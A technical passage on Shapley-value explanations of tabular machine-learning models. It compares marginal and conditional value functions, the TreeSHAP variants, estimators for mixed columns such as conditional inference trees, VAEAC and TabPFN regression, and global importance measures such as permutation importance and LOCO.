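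Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes, as Kumar and colleagues show for redundant features. Suppose the table in the income example gains an exact copy of spending, which the model also ignores. Income's conditional value falls from 0.55 to 0.40, because income adds 1 in the third of the orders where it comes first and only the 0.1 that spending leaves unexplained in the rest. The two spending columns get 0.30 each, so their total of 0.60 exceeds the value of income, the only column the model uses. The marginal values stay at 1 for income and 0 for each spending column.

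This matters for audits when a sensitive feature has a close stand-in. Two auditors of the same model could report different amounts of influence for the sensitive feature because one listed the stand-in as a separate feature and the other didn't.

### The argument over which to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values by treating the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish a person's actual income from the number that someone enters as income. Entering a different number changes the output but doesn't change the other entries. In causal notation, "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than merely observes, and the expected output after setting the known inputs is exactly the marginal value function:

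$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The equation holds regardless of how income and spending influence each other in the world. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity even though their paper defined the wrong one, so better estimates of conditional expectations would make SHAP worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland had proposed such estimates a few months earlier in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). They argue that v(S) should be close to the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the guess of that prediction with the smallest average squared error.

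They applied their method to a model of mortgage default whose 28 features summarised a year of customers' account balances and transactions. The marginal and conditional values were nearly equal for features that had little correlation with the others, but differed widely for some strongly correlated ones. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under the marginal method.

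Both teams also ran simulations, but each measured errors against its own definition of the correct attribution. For a linear model, Janzing and colleagues took it to be the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal value. Aas and colleagues used the conditional value. Each team's preferred method had smaller errors, so these results don't help in choosing between the two.

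Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the row with a single baseline chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. If no baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over randomly drawn baselines, which gives marginal Shapley values when the baselines come from the data.

Kumar and colleagues reject both options because marginal values depend on the model's behaviour where it has learned little, and conditional values require extra modelling and a debatable choice of features. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as general measures of feature importance and advise using them only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

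Frye and colleagues interpret conditional values as measuring how much each feature reveals about the outcome. This interpretation applies if the model predicts the true probability of the outcome, because its conditional value function then gives the probability of that outcome given only the known features.

They checked this on survey data, using ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These gains agreed with the averaged conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features. So a conditional value can be informative about the data even when it is nonzero for a column the model ignores.

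### Chen and colleagues' experiments

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal values suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional values suit someone who wants to learn about relationships in the data. They tested this with linear models and, for the conditional values, assumed that the features followed a joint normal distribution.

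The team trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For every applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value. They then reset up to ten features to their means, in ranked order, and measured the predicted log odds of default after each reset. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

This result follows from the arithmetic of logistic regression. Resetting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could reduce the risk faster. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument without testing it independently. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay the same, which correlations often make unrealistic.

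**Mortality and body mass index.** The second dataset covered 25,535 people from NHANES, a US health survey. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The team deliberately left out body mass index, which is correlated with some of these features.

Body mass index received a marginal value of zero. When the team included it in the conditional calculation, it received a nonzero value and the other features became relatively less important. Chen and colleagues suggest using this effect to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded sensitive feature, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find them.

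The third experiment used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The team simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and then adding noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions.

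The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list. If the lasso keeps the wrong member of a correlated group, the right gene has a marginal value of zero, but it can still get credit under conditional values because it is correlated with the gene the lasso kept. This helps a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who would rather have a few extra candidates than miss the right one. A high conditional value still doesn't show that a gene causes the response, since the gene may only be correlated with one that does.

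The team got a similar improvement by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that tends to spread weight across correlated genes. With marginal values, the elastic net recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation for the lasso.

Chen and colleagues' rule is a sensible starting point. A rejected applicant usually needs to know about the lender's model, while a researcher looking for risk factors needs to know about the data. But choosing marginal values for the applicant doesn't make the model's outputs on implausible rows any more meaningful. If the two kinds of value differ greatly for an applicant, the lender should find out which correlated columns cause the difference before giving reasons for the rejection.

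### Arguments since 2024

Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed, arguing that a conditional Shapley value for two features averages two opposite causal assumptions. For example, income should be revealed before spending if income causes spending, but the reverse order is right if spending causes income.

| Assumption | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Income causes spending | 1 | 0 |
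| Spending causes income | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The averages equal the conditional values. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values means treating correlation as causation, in both directions at once. By contrast, the problems with marginal values come from sparse data or poor extrapolation, which Rozenfeld regards as practical problems that analysts can at least partly fix.

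The arithmetic is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. A conditional expectation can describe what an observer would predict from partial information, which requires no causal assumption. For example, someone who knows only that an applicant spends a lot can reasonably expect a high income. The argument does show that analysts should not read 0.45 as the effect of spending.

*RelShap* (2026) offers a compromise between the two kinds of Shapley value for tables in which one column determines another, as exact age determines an age band. It fills in the matching band when age is known, but when only the band is known, it draws ages from everyone, as the marginal method does. In a linear model, this moves half of the band's marginal attribution to age. The method removes some impossible rows, but a band of 30 to 39 can still appear with an age of 60.

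*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) discusses a different kind of value function. In its example, the model is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with two correlated normal features, and the conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ includes terms that depend only on $x_2$, such as $-\rho x_2/2$. A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it is the function of the known features closest to the model's output. The paper favours oblique projections, which account for the dependence between features and aim to avoid mixing their effects. It notes that theoretical criteria for choosing a value function are recent.

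Researchers have not settled on a standard. Olsen and Christensen wrote in February 2026 that conditional values had become standard in Shapley-based explanation. In September, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reported that recent releases of TreeSHAP, one of the most widely used implementations, use marginal values by default. The paper acknowledges the causal argument for marginal values but bases its own global measure on conditional ones.

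### The two versions of TreeSHAP

The interventional version of TreeSHAP calculates exact marginal Shapley values for a given set of background rows. Using more rows gives a better estimate for the whole population but takes longer. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

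The path-dependent version needs no background data. It computes v(S) by sending the explained row down each tree. It follows the row's own branch at splits on known features and both branches at splits on unknown features, weighting each of the two by the share of training rows that took it. This method is meant to approximate conditional expectations.

Filom and colleagues showed that it generally matches neither value function. Their example is a function of two features that outputs 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, it outputs 1 when $x_1$ is negative and 2 when $x_1$ is positive.

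| Signs of the features | Share of rows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| $x_1$ positive, $x_2$ negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| $x_1$ negative, $x_2$ positive | 27% | 1 |
| Both positive | 39% | 2 |

One tree computes this function by splitting on $x_2$ first, and another by splitting on $x_1$ first. For a row with a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$, the function outputs 1, which is 0.74 below the average.

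When only $x_1$ is known, the tree that starts with $x_2$ follows both branches at its first split. It gives 34% of the weight to the output of 2.03 and 66% to the output of 1, for an average of 1.35. The tree that starts with $x_1$ follows only its negative branch, where 33 of every 60 training rows have a negative $x_2$, so the average is 1.57. The two trees also give different averages when only $x_2$ is known. The resulting Shapley values are as follows.

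| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree, if the columns record only signs | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The larger attribution goes to $x_1$ in one tree and to $x_2$ in the other, although the trees give the same output for every possible row. The two first splits score almost equally well on the usual criteria for growing trees. Small differences in a lender's training sample could therefore determine which tree it gets, and switching trees would change the main reason given to 27% of its customers for their score.

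The last row of the table helps explain the discrepancy. If the columns record only signs, each tree gives the correct conditional expectation when only its first split feature is known, and the marginal expectation when only the other feature is known. Path-dependent values are therefore a mixture of the two kinds of Shapley value that depends on the layout of the tree.

Experiments also show that path-dependent values are poor substitutes for conditional ones. In one of Aas and colleagues' simulations with ten dependent features, TreeSHAP's average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. In Frye and colleagues' drug survey, TreeSHAP's results roughly followed the marginal values. Kumar and colleagues classify the path-dependent version as conditional but note that, unlike a true conditional method, it cannot credit a feature on which no tree splits.

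The "feature_perturbation" setting in the SHAP library selects the version. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the library's tree explainer had moved to marginal values. Filom and colleagues list "interventional" as the default, which agrees with the September 2026 report on recent releases. But the interventional version needs background data, so TreeSHAP values computed from only a model and a row to explain are path-dependent, whatever the nominal default.

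For some models, analysts can get marginal values without choosing background rows. The boosting library CatBoost grows symmetric trees, in which every split at the same depth uses the same feature and threshold. Filom and colleagues derived a formula that calculates marginal values for these trees from the training data records stored in them. Its accuracy depends on the size of the whole training set rather than that of a background sample of a few hundred rows.

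Because "SHAP" can refer to any of these quantities, Sarpong and Commey include the value function in their ten-item reporting checklist. For tree models, studies should also give the TreeSHAP version and identify any background rows, since readers cannot recover either from the attributions.

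## Estimating conditional Shapley values with mixed columns

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a poor substitute for conditional Shapley values, so an analyst who wants them has to estimate the conditional value function another way. Two of the function's values, the average prediction and the prediction itself, need no extra work. For a table with $M$ columns, the analyst has to estimate the other $2^M - 2$ values for each explained row, which means 254 estimates for 8 columns and 16,382 for 14.

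Each of these expectations is a separate statistical problem. When age and occupation are known, the estimator needs the incomes and regions typical of people with that age and occupation. When only income is known, it needs the ages, occupations and regions typical of people with that income. The known and unknown features can each include numbers, labels or both, but many standard tools for modelling dependence accept only numbers.

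One-hot encoding turns every label into numbers but increases the number of feature sets. Patel's 12 census columns became 106 after encoding. If each encoded column counts as a feature, the number of sets rises from about 4,000 to about $8 \times 10^{31}$.

### Sampling and regression

There are two ways to estimate v(S). The first is to model the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, draw K sets of values from it, and average the model's outputs:

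$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Sampling the unknown features independently of the known ones gives the marginal value function. Papers on conditional Shapley values call this the independence method and use it as their reference point.

The second way is to fit an ordinary regression that predicts the model's output from the known columns alone, then evaluate it at the explained row. This estimates the conditional expectation without estimating the distribution, because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error.

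In the earlier example of income and spending, the conditional value when only spending is known was 0.9. A sampler estimates this value by averaging the incomes of people who spend as much as the applicant. Regressing the model's output on spending produces a line with a slope of 0.9, which gives the same value.

With 1,000 draws per set of features, a sampler has to run the explained model 16 million times to explain one row of a 14-column table, whereas regression needs the model's output only once per training row. Fitting the regressions can take days, but explaining a new row is then almost instant, which suits a lender that has to explain every decision.

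### Samplers for numerical columns

The Gaussian sampler assumes that all columns together follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The unknown features given the known ones then also follow a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

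For the applicant's income given spending, these formulas give a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44.

Incomes are usually skewed, and the Gaussian copula handles this skew. It replaces each value with its rank in the column, converts the rank to the matching point of a normal distribution, samples on that normal scale, and converts the draws back to the column's original scale. Someone at the 84th percentile of spending has a normal score of 1. The typical draw for income then has a score of 0.9, which converts to the 82nd percentile of actual incomes, however skewed they are.

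The empirical method assumes no particular shape for the features' distribution. It measures how far each training row is from the explained row on the known features, using a distance that accounts for the columns' spreads and correlations. A kernel turns these distances into weights, and the method keeps the rows with the largest weights until they make up, say, 95% of the total. It fills in the unknown features from each of these rows and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs. When many features are known, few training rows are close on all of them, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

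None of the three methods handles categorical columns. A Gaussian sampler applied to a yes-or-no column for permanent employment can return 0.37 or −0.2. A copula needs ranks, and regions have no natural order. The empirical method could switch to Gower distance, but then the analyst again has to decide how many dollars of income difference count as much as a change of job type.

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026), a recent Gaussian variant, by default fills in the unknown features with their conditional means instead of sampling them. This is exact for a linear model but can fail badly for trees. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes more than one standard deviation above average and 0 otherwise. Given our applicant's spending, the conditional mean income is 0.9 standard deviations above average, so the model outputs 0, although 41% of people who spend that much earn enough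 for a 1. In tests on boosted trees, the method's values closely matched KernelSHAP's, but that isn't evidence of accurate conditional values if KernelSHAP drew the unknown features independently.

### Conditional inference trees

*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) proposed a sampler that works on the original columns, whatever their types. For each set S of known features, it grows one tree that uses them to predict all the unknown features at once.

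1. Test whether the unknown features are statistically independent of the known ones. Each known feature gets its own test, and the procedure combines the results into one overall p-value.
2. If the overall p-value is above a threshold, stop splitting. Otherwise choose the known feature with the smallest p-value.
3. Find the best point, or the best grouping of categories, at which to split that feature, and repeat from step 1 in each branch.
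4. Send the explained row down the finished tree and draw training rows from the leaf where it lands. Copy their values for the unknown features.

Suppose we know employment and age but not income and region. The tree might split first on employment and then, among people without permanent jobs, on age at 30. For a 24-year-old temporary worker, the sampler draws pairs of income and region from the training rows of temporary workers under 30.

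An ordinary decision tree compares every split of every column together. In a mixed table, this favors columns with many possible splits. Income has thousands and a yes-or-no column has only one, so the tree is more likely to choose income by chance. Testing each column first, and only then choosing a split point, removes that advantage.

Every draw copies its unknown values from a single real person, so the categories are always valid and the unknown values are consistent with one another. The copied values may be less consistent with the known ones. For example, if a leaf covers everyone under 30, the sampler can give a 17-year-old the doctorate of a 29-year-old.

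The threshold controls how readily the tree splits. Redelmeier and colleagues used 0.5, which is far more permissive than the 0.05 typically used in significance tests. If the columns are independent, the tree often doesn't split, and the method then gives the same answer as marginal sampling.

### One network for every set

Fitting a new tree for each set of columns requires 16,382 trees for a table of 14 columns. In *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) instead train a single variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), a generative model that covers every set.

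VAEAC consists of three neural networks. During training, the procedure hides some features of each row. The full encoder maps the complete row to a probability distribution over a few latent variables. The masked encoder does the same using only the visible features. The decoder predicts the hidden features from the latent variables and the visible features. Training improves these predictions and moves the masked encoder's distribution closer to the full encoder's.

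To explain a prediction, the analyst hides the features outside S. The masked encoder produces latent values, and the decoder turns them into a distribution for each hidden column. For a categorical column, this distribution gives the probability of each category. Repeated draws produce the rows that the model being explained then scores. The method also accepts rows with missing entries.

Training also requires choosing which features to hide. Olsen and colleagues found that hiding some sets of features more often than others greatly improved the results on simulated tables with many columns.

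### Separate and surrogate regression

Separate regression fits a new regression for each set S. The inputs are the known columns, and the target is the explained model's prediction, not the actual outcome. Any regression method that accepts categories works. The explained model runs only on real training rows, so the method never has to create implausible ones.

Surrogate regression fits one model for all the sets. It copies each training row once per set, replaces the hidden values with 0, and adds a yes-or-no column for every feature showing whether that feature is hidden. Without these markers, an applicant whose employment is hidden would look the same as one who has no permanent job, since both have a 0 in that column.

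Copying expands a table with 1,000 rows and 8 columns to 254,000 rows. The Adult census data, with 30,000 training rows and 14 columns, would grow to 491 million rows, so in practice the analyst has to train on a sample of the copies.

### The first test on mixed columns

Redelmeier and colleagues tested their trees on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. They drew four correlated normal variables, cut two of them into four categories each, and fitted a linear model to 1,000 rows. The table gives the average absolute error of the Shapley values at four levels of correlation, and the time to explain one row.

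| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Seconds per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.352 | 0.651 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, one-hot columns | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.242 | 5.91 |
| Empirical, one-hot columns | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.76 |
| Trees, one-hot columns | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 1.51 |
| Trees, original columns | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.08 |

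At a correlation of 0.9, assuming independence gave an error seven times that of the trees. But the Gaussian method was the most accurate at correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.1 even the independence method was slightly more accurate than the trees.

The design favoured the Gaussian method because the data came from normal variables and the model was linear. For a linear model, only the averages of the unknown features matter, so sampling a value of 0.37 for a yes/no feature such as having a permanent job does no harm. A tree ensemble would have to send that value down one branch or the other, so the Gaussian method's advantage at moderate correlations may not carry over to the models lenders use.

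One-hot encoding accounts for most of the difference in speed. The team used three yes-or-no columns for each four-category feature, which doubled the number of columns from 4 to 8 and raised the number of sets of columns from 16 to 256. The methods that used these encoded columns took between 9 and 72 times as long as the trees on the original columns.

Encoding can also reduce accuracy. The two versions of the tree method use the same sampler, so comparing their errors shows the effect of encoding. On a table of three categorical columns with four categories each, at a correlation of 0.9, the error was 0.068 with one-hot columns and 0.029 without them. Part of the gap may arise because adding up the encoded columns' Shapley values generally doesn't give the Shapley value of the original column.

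On purely categorical tables, the trees outperformed the independence method by even more. With ten columns of four categories each and a correlation of 0.9, the trees' error was 0.07 and the independence method's was 0.34. Redelmeier and colleagues write that their trees always beat the one-hot methods on such tables, but their results include a few exceptions at correlations of 0.1 and 0.3.

### Scoring an estimator without the true values

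On real data nobody knows the true conditional expectations. Frye and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't need them. It compares each estimate of v(S) with the full prediction and averages the squared differences over all N test rows and all sets except the empty and the full one:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{[i]}) - \hat v(S, x^{[i]})\bigr)^2.$$

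At first sight this is odd, because v(S) isn't supposed to equal the full prediction. But the expected squared difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(f - \hat v)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f - v)^2 + \mathbb{E}(v - \hat v)^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because v is the average of f given the known features, and v̂ depends only on those features. The first part is the variation in f that the known features don't explain, which is the same for every estimator. The second part is the estimator's error, so a lower score means a better estimate.

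The income example shows both parts. The score is averaged over two sets, income alone and spending alone. With income known, both value functions give the exact output. With spending known, the true conditional expectation leaves a variance of 0.19, so a perfect estimator scores 0.095. The marginal value function does not depend on spending, so it leaves the whole variance of 1 and scores 0.5. The difference of 0.405 is its error as an estimate of the conditional function. Using this score therefore assumes that conditional values are the right target, which is what the two camps disagree about.

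Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out two weaknesses of this score. The lowest possible score is unknown on real data, so the score can rank estimators but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures errors in v, which may partly cancel in the Shapley formula. In simulations, though, estimators with low scores usually had small errors in their Shapley values.

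Another mismatch is that the score weights all sets equally, whereas KernelSHAP's regression puts most of its weight on nearly empty and nearly full sets. In a table of 14 columns, 82% of the sets have between five and nine known features, but they get only 23% of the regression's weight. An estimator could therefore get the best score by doing well on the sets that matter least to the attribution.

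### TabPFN as the regression

Separate regression was long limited to models that fit in seconds, because it needs one model for each set of known columns. TabPFN removes the training step, and in February 2026 Olsen and Christensen used it to explain other models. For each set, they gave TabPFN the known columns of the training table, with the explained model's predictions as labels, and it returned the estimates of v(S) in one pass.

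The first simulation used eight correlated normal features and a model with curved effects and interactions. The samplers that assumed normal or nearly normal data were the most accurate, as expected when that assumption is true. They became notably worse when a skewed distribution replaced the normal one. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat the trees and VAEAC.

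The tests on real data use the datasets, models and scores from an earlier comparison. The table shows MSE_v on three of the five datasets and, for TabPFN, gives the best result among its versions. The Abalone task is to predict a shellfish's age from its sex and seven measurements. Projection pursuit, also used for the Abalone model, adds up smooth curves, each fitted to a weighted sum of the columns.

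| Estimator | Abalone, smooth model | Wine, random forest | Adult, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 9.144 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.185 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.213 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.142 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best score on Abalone, about 3% below VAEAC's. That percentage understates the improvement because both scores include an unknown amount that no estimator can remove. If that amount were 1.10, TabPFN would have cut the remaining error roughly in half, from 0.080 to 0.042.

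TabPFN also cut the time from about 12 hours with VAEAC to 4 minutes, but TabPFN ran on a GPU and VAEAC ran on a CPU. Separate projection pursuit took under 4 minutes on a CPU and scored 1.185, almost the same as VAEAC. Switching from VAEAC to a fast regression therefore saves most of the time, even without a foundation model. On a dataset of diabetes patients, separate linear regressions took two seconds and scored 0.126, while TabPFN scored 0.125.

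Tree-based regressions still outperformed TabPFN when the explained model was built from trees. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse in such cases. That is fair for Adult, where TabPFN took three days and the best tree-based estimator took 35. Tuning accounts for most of the time tree-based estimators need. A random forest with default settings scored 0.028 on Adult after about 13 hours of training, slightly better than TabPFN.

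The gap was large on Wine. Two of the three versions of TabPFN scored between 0.142 and 0.145, so their estimates were hardly closer to the true conditional expectations than the independence method's. The third version, which had also trained on real tables, reached 0.129, still far from the random forests' 0.071. Those real tables may have included some of the test datasets, but the authors expect this to have little effect because the network would have learned to predict wine quality rather than another model's expected output.

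These results provide less evidence about mixed columns than the number of datasets suggests. Only one of Abalone's eight columns is categorical, and all of Wine's are numerical. Adult is the real test of mixed data, and the leading estimators differ by a few thousandths on it.

The team also tried to avoid a separate pass for each set by giving TabPFN the complete table as context and marking the unknown features of the explained row as missing. This worked badly, with scores of 5.8 to 7.3 on Abalone, probably because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding training rows with hidden columns to the context, and using a separate context for each number of known features, lowered the score to 1.175. This took more than two and a half hours, because TabPFN has to process the larger context in every pass.

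Olsen and Christensen limited that context to 50,000 rows and expected the approach to improve as the limit rose. They tested TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5, and later versions accept far more rows. TabPFN normally averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs. Using one pass instead cut the total time in the simulation from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

### Choosing an estimator in shapr

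Most explanation software calculates only marginal Shapley values. The main exception is shapr, an R package with a Python version called shaprpy. The analyst supplies the model, the rows to explain, training rows, the average prediction and the name of an estimator. The package offers all the samplers above and both kinds of regression. For tables with only categorical columns, it can also calculate the conditional probabilities by counting how often each combination of categories occurs.

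The comparisons support these starting points:

| Situation | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Columns nearly independent | Independence |
| Numerical columns, roughly normal | Gaussian, or the copula if columns are skewed |
| Categorical columns with few categories | Observed frequencies |
| Mixed columns, few enough to fit a model per set | Conditional inference trees or separate regression |
| Mixed columns, too many for that | VAEAC, or surrogate regression on sampled copies |

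The best regression method usually resembles the model being explained, such as trees for a tree ensemble and projection pursuit or TabPFN for a smooth model. The default in shapr is linear regression, which scored 1.58 on Abalone, worse than any other separate regression tested. An analyst who selects regression in shapr should therefore also choose the regression model rather than keep the default.

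Jullum and colleagues recommend trying several estimators and comparing their MSE_v, which the package calculates automatically. The package also lets the analyst use different estimators for different numbers of known features. When only one feature is known, the sampler has to draw nearly a whole row and may need trees or VAEAC, but a simple normal distribution may be enough when all but one are known.

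If the analyst fits a model together with its one-hot encoding step, shapr explains the original columns, as in the pipeline approach to KernelSHAP.

The package also reduces the number of sets. It samples them in pairs, each set with its complement, and corrects their weights for the chance that the sample missed them. With these two changes, 5% to 50% of the sets were enough to match the accuracy of ordinary KernelSHAP sampling. For tables with more than five features, shapr adds sets in rounds and stops when the typical row satisfies

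$$\frac{\max_j \mathrm{sd}(\phi_j)}{\max_j \phi_j - \min_j \phi_j} < t,$$

where sd is the uncertainty due to sampling the sets and t is a small threshold. In a demonstration with seven features and a threshold of 0.02, it stopped after 90 of the 128 sets.

These standard deviations measure only the uncertainty from leaving out some sets. They would be just as small if the estimator of v(S) were badly wrong, for example because it assumed normality for a column that is zero for most people. An analyst needs MSE_v to detect such an error.

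### Where cost still favours marginal values

Jullum and colleagues attribute the continued popularity of marginal values to simpler computation and easy-to-use software. But whether marginal values are faster to compute depends on the algorithm. Marginal sampling took four hours to explain 250 wines because it ran a random forest for every draw, whereas estimating conditional values with separate TabPFN regressions took 9 to 28 minutes on a graphics processor. On the Abalone dataset, the two methods took about the same time. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal values much faster because it doesn't have to evaluate every subset of features.

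Sampling the feature sets makes moderately wide tables manageable. For the 162 people in the test, TabPFN with a single pass needed about 11 hours for all 16,382 sets of the Adult data, or 2.4 seconds per set. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 sets would take about 80 minutes.

*Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider table to predict how easily explosives ignite on impact, and interprets the predictions with Shapley values. Each row has three facts about the experiment and 152 molecular descriptors, which include counts, continuous measurements and categories. These 155 columns have about $5 \times 10^{46}$ subsets. Unlike marginal sampling, some methods fit a separate model for each subset, so they can cover only a tiny sample of them.

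The other difficulty is a shortage of data, which a faster computer would not fix. The table has 1,533 measurements but only 516 different compounds, and nearly a third of the measurements are of a single explosive. A few exact descriptor values may identify a compound, so conditional Shapley values can run into the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found with unique values. Marginal Shapley values avoid this problem, but they require scoring combinations of descriptors that may not belong to any real compound.

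## Ranking features over a whole dataset

A lender that wants to know which columns its model depends on, or which ones it could stop collecting, needs one number per column for the whole dataset. Averaging the sizes of many local attributions gives such a number. But that average measures how far a column moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate, so a column the model has overfitted to can score highly. Most global measures are therefore based on how much worse the model predicts when a column is removed, though their definitions of removal differ.

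### Impurity importance and columns with many split points

Impurity importance, also called Gini importance, is a by-product of training and takes the least computation of any measure for tree ensembles. It adds up the reductions in Gini impurity from every split on a column, weighted by the number of rows at each split. When the outcome has two classes, the Gini impurity of a group of rows is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. If half of the applicants in a group defaulted, the impurity is 0.5. A split into two equal branches with default rates of 30% and 70% lowers it by 0.08, to 0.42. Impurity importance measures how much the column helped the trees fit their training rows, which can include fitting noise.

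The measure is biased toward columns with many possible split points because ordinary trees are too. A yes-or-no column can be split in only one way, whereas a column with four unordered categories can be split into two groups in seven ways, and one with twenty categories in 524,287 ways. If each split had an independent 5% chance of looking useful by luck, a column with seven possible splits would have about a 30% chance of at least one looking useful, compared with 5% for a column with one. Real splits of the same column overlap, so the advantage is smaller than this, but the column with more possible splits always has it.

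*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated the effect on simulated tables of 120 rows. Each table had one continuous column and four columns with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulation, the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any column, but over 1,000 tables Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous column and those with many categories. In the second, the two-category column shifted the probability of the outcome from 30% to 70%, and Gini importance failed to identify it.

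Permutation importance, the rise in a model's error after someone shuffles one column, did better, but still not well. It averaged about zero for useless columns, as it should. But it varied far more across datasets for the column with 20 categories than for the others, so that column could rank first by chance in any one dataset.

The team traced the problem to two sources. Trees prefer columns with many possible splits, and each tree is usually trained on rows drawn with replacement, which duplicates some rows and exaggerates chance associations, especially in columns with many categories. Their remedy was to use conditional inference trees, which don't have that preference, and to draw rows without replacement. When the informative column shifted the probability only from 40% to 60%, permutation importance ranked it first in 73% of tables with this remedy and in 41% with an ordinary random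 forest.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a correction to impurity importance that removes its bias towards columns with many categories and adds almost no computation. An analyst who wants a fast ranking from a forest has little reason to use the uncorrected version on a table that mixes numbers and categories.

### Shuffling a column or refitting without it

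Permutation importance keeps the trained model and shuffles one column of its input. The main alternative, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), deletes the column, trains a new model on the rest and compares the two models' errors. The two methods' importance scores can differ by a factor of ten when features are correlated.

Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the model has learned $f = x_1 + x_2$ exactly. Shuffling gives each row a value $x_1'$ from another row, so the prediction changes by $x_1' - x_1$. The two values are independent, and the mean squared error rises by

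$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - x_1')^2\bigr] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

A model refitted without $x_1$ can still guess it from $x_2$. The best guess is $0.9x_2$, so the new model is $1.9x_2$. It misses only the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't predict, and the error rises by

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - 0.9x_2) = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19.$$

Both numbers are right. The lender's current model will lose 2 if the system that supplies $x_1$ breaks and starts delivering other people's values, while a model retrained after the lender stops buying $x_1$ will lose 0.19.

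Two other measures fall between these. Conditional permutation replaces $x_1$ only with values from rows that have a similar $x_2$. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's total reduction in error among the features. The table gives the importance of $x_1$ under each measure, along with how useful $x_1$ is as the only predictor.

| Measure | Question it answers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
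|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse does this model get if the column is scrambled? | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | How much worse does it get if the column loses only what the others can't supply? | 2 | 0.38 |
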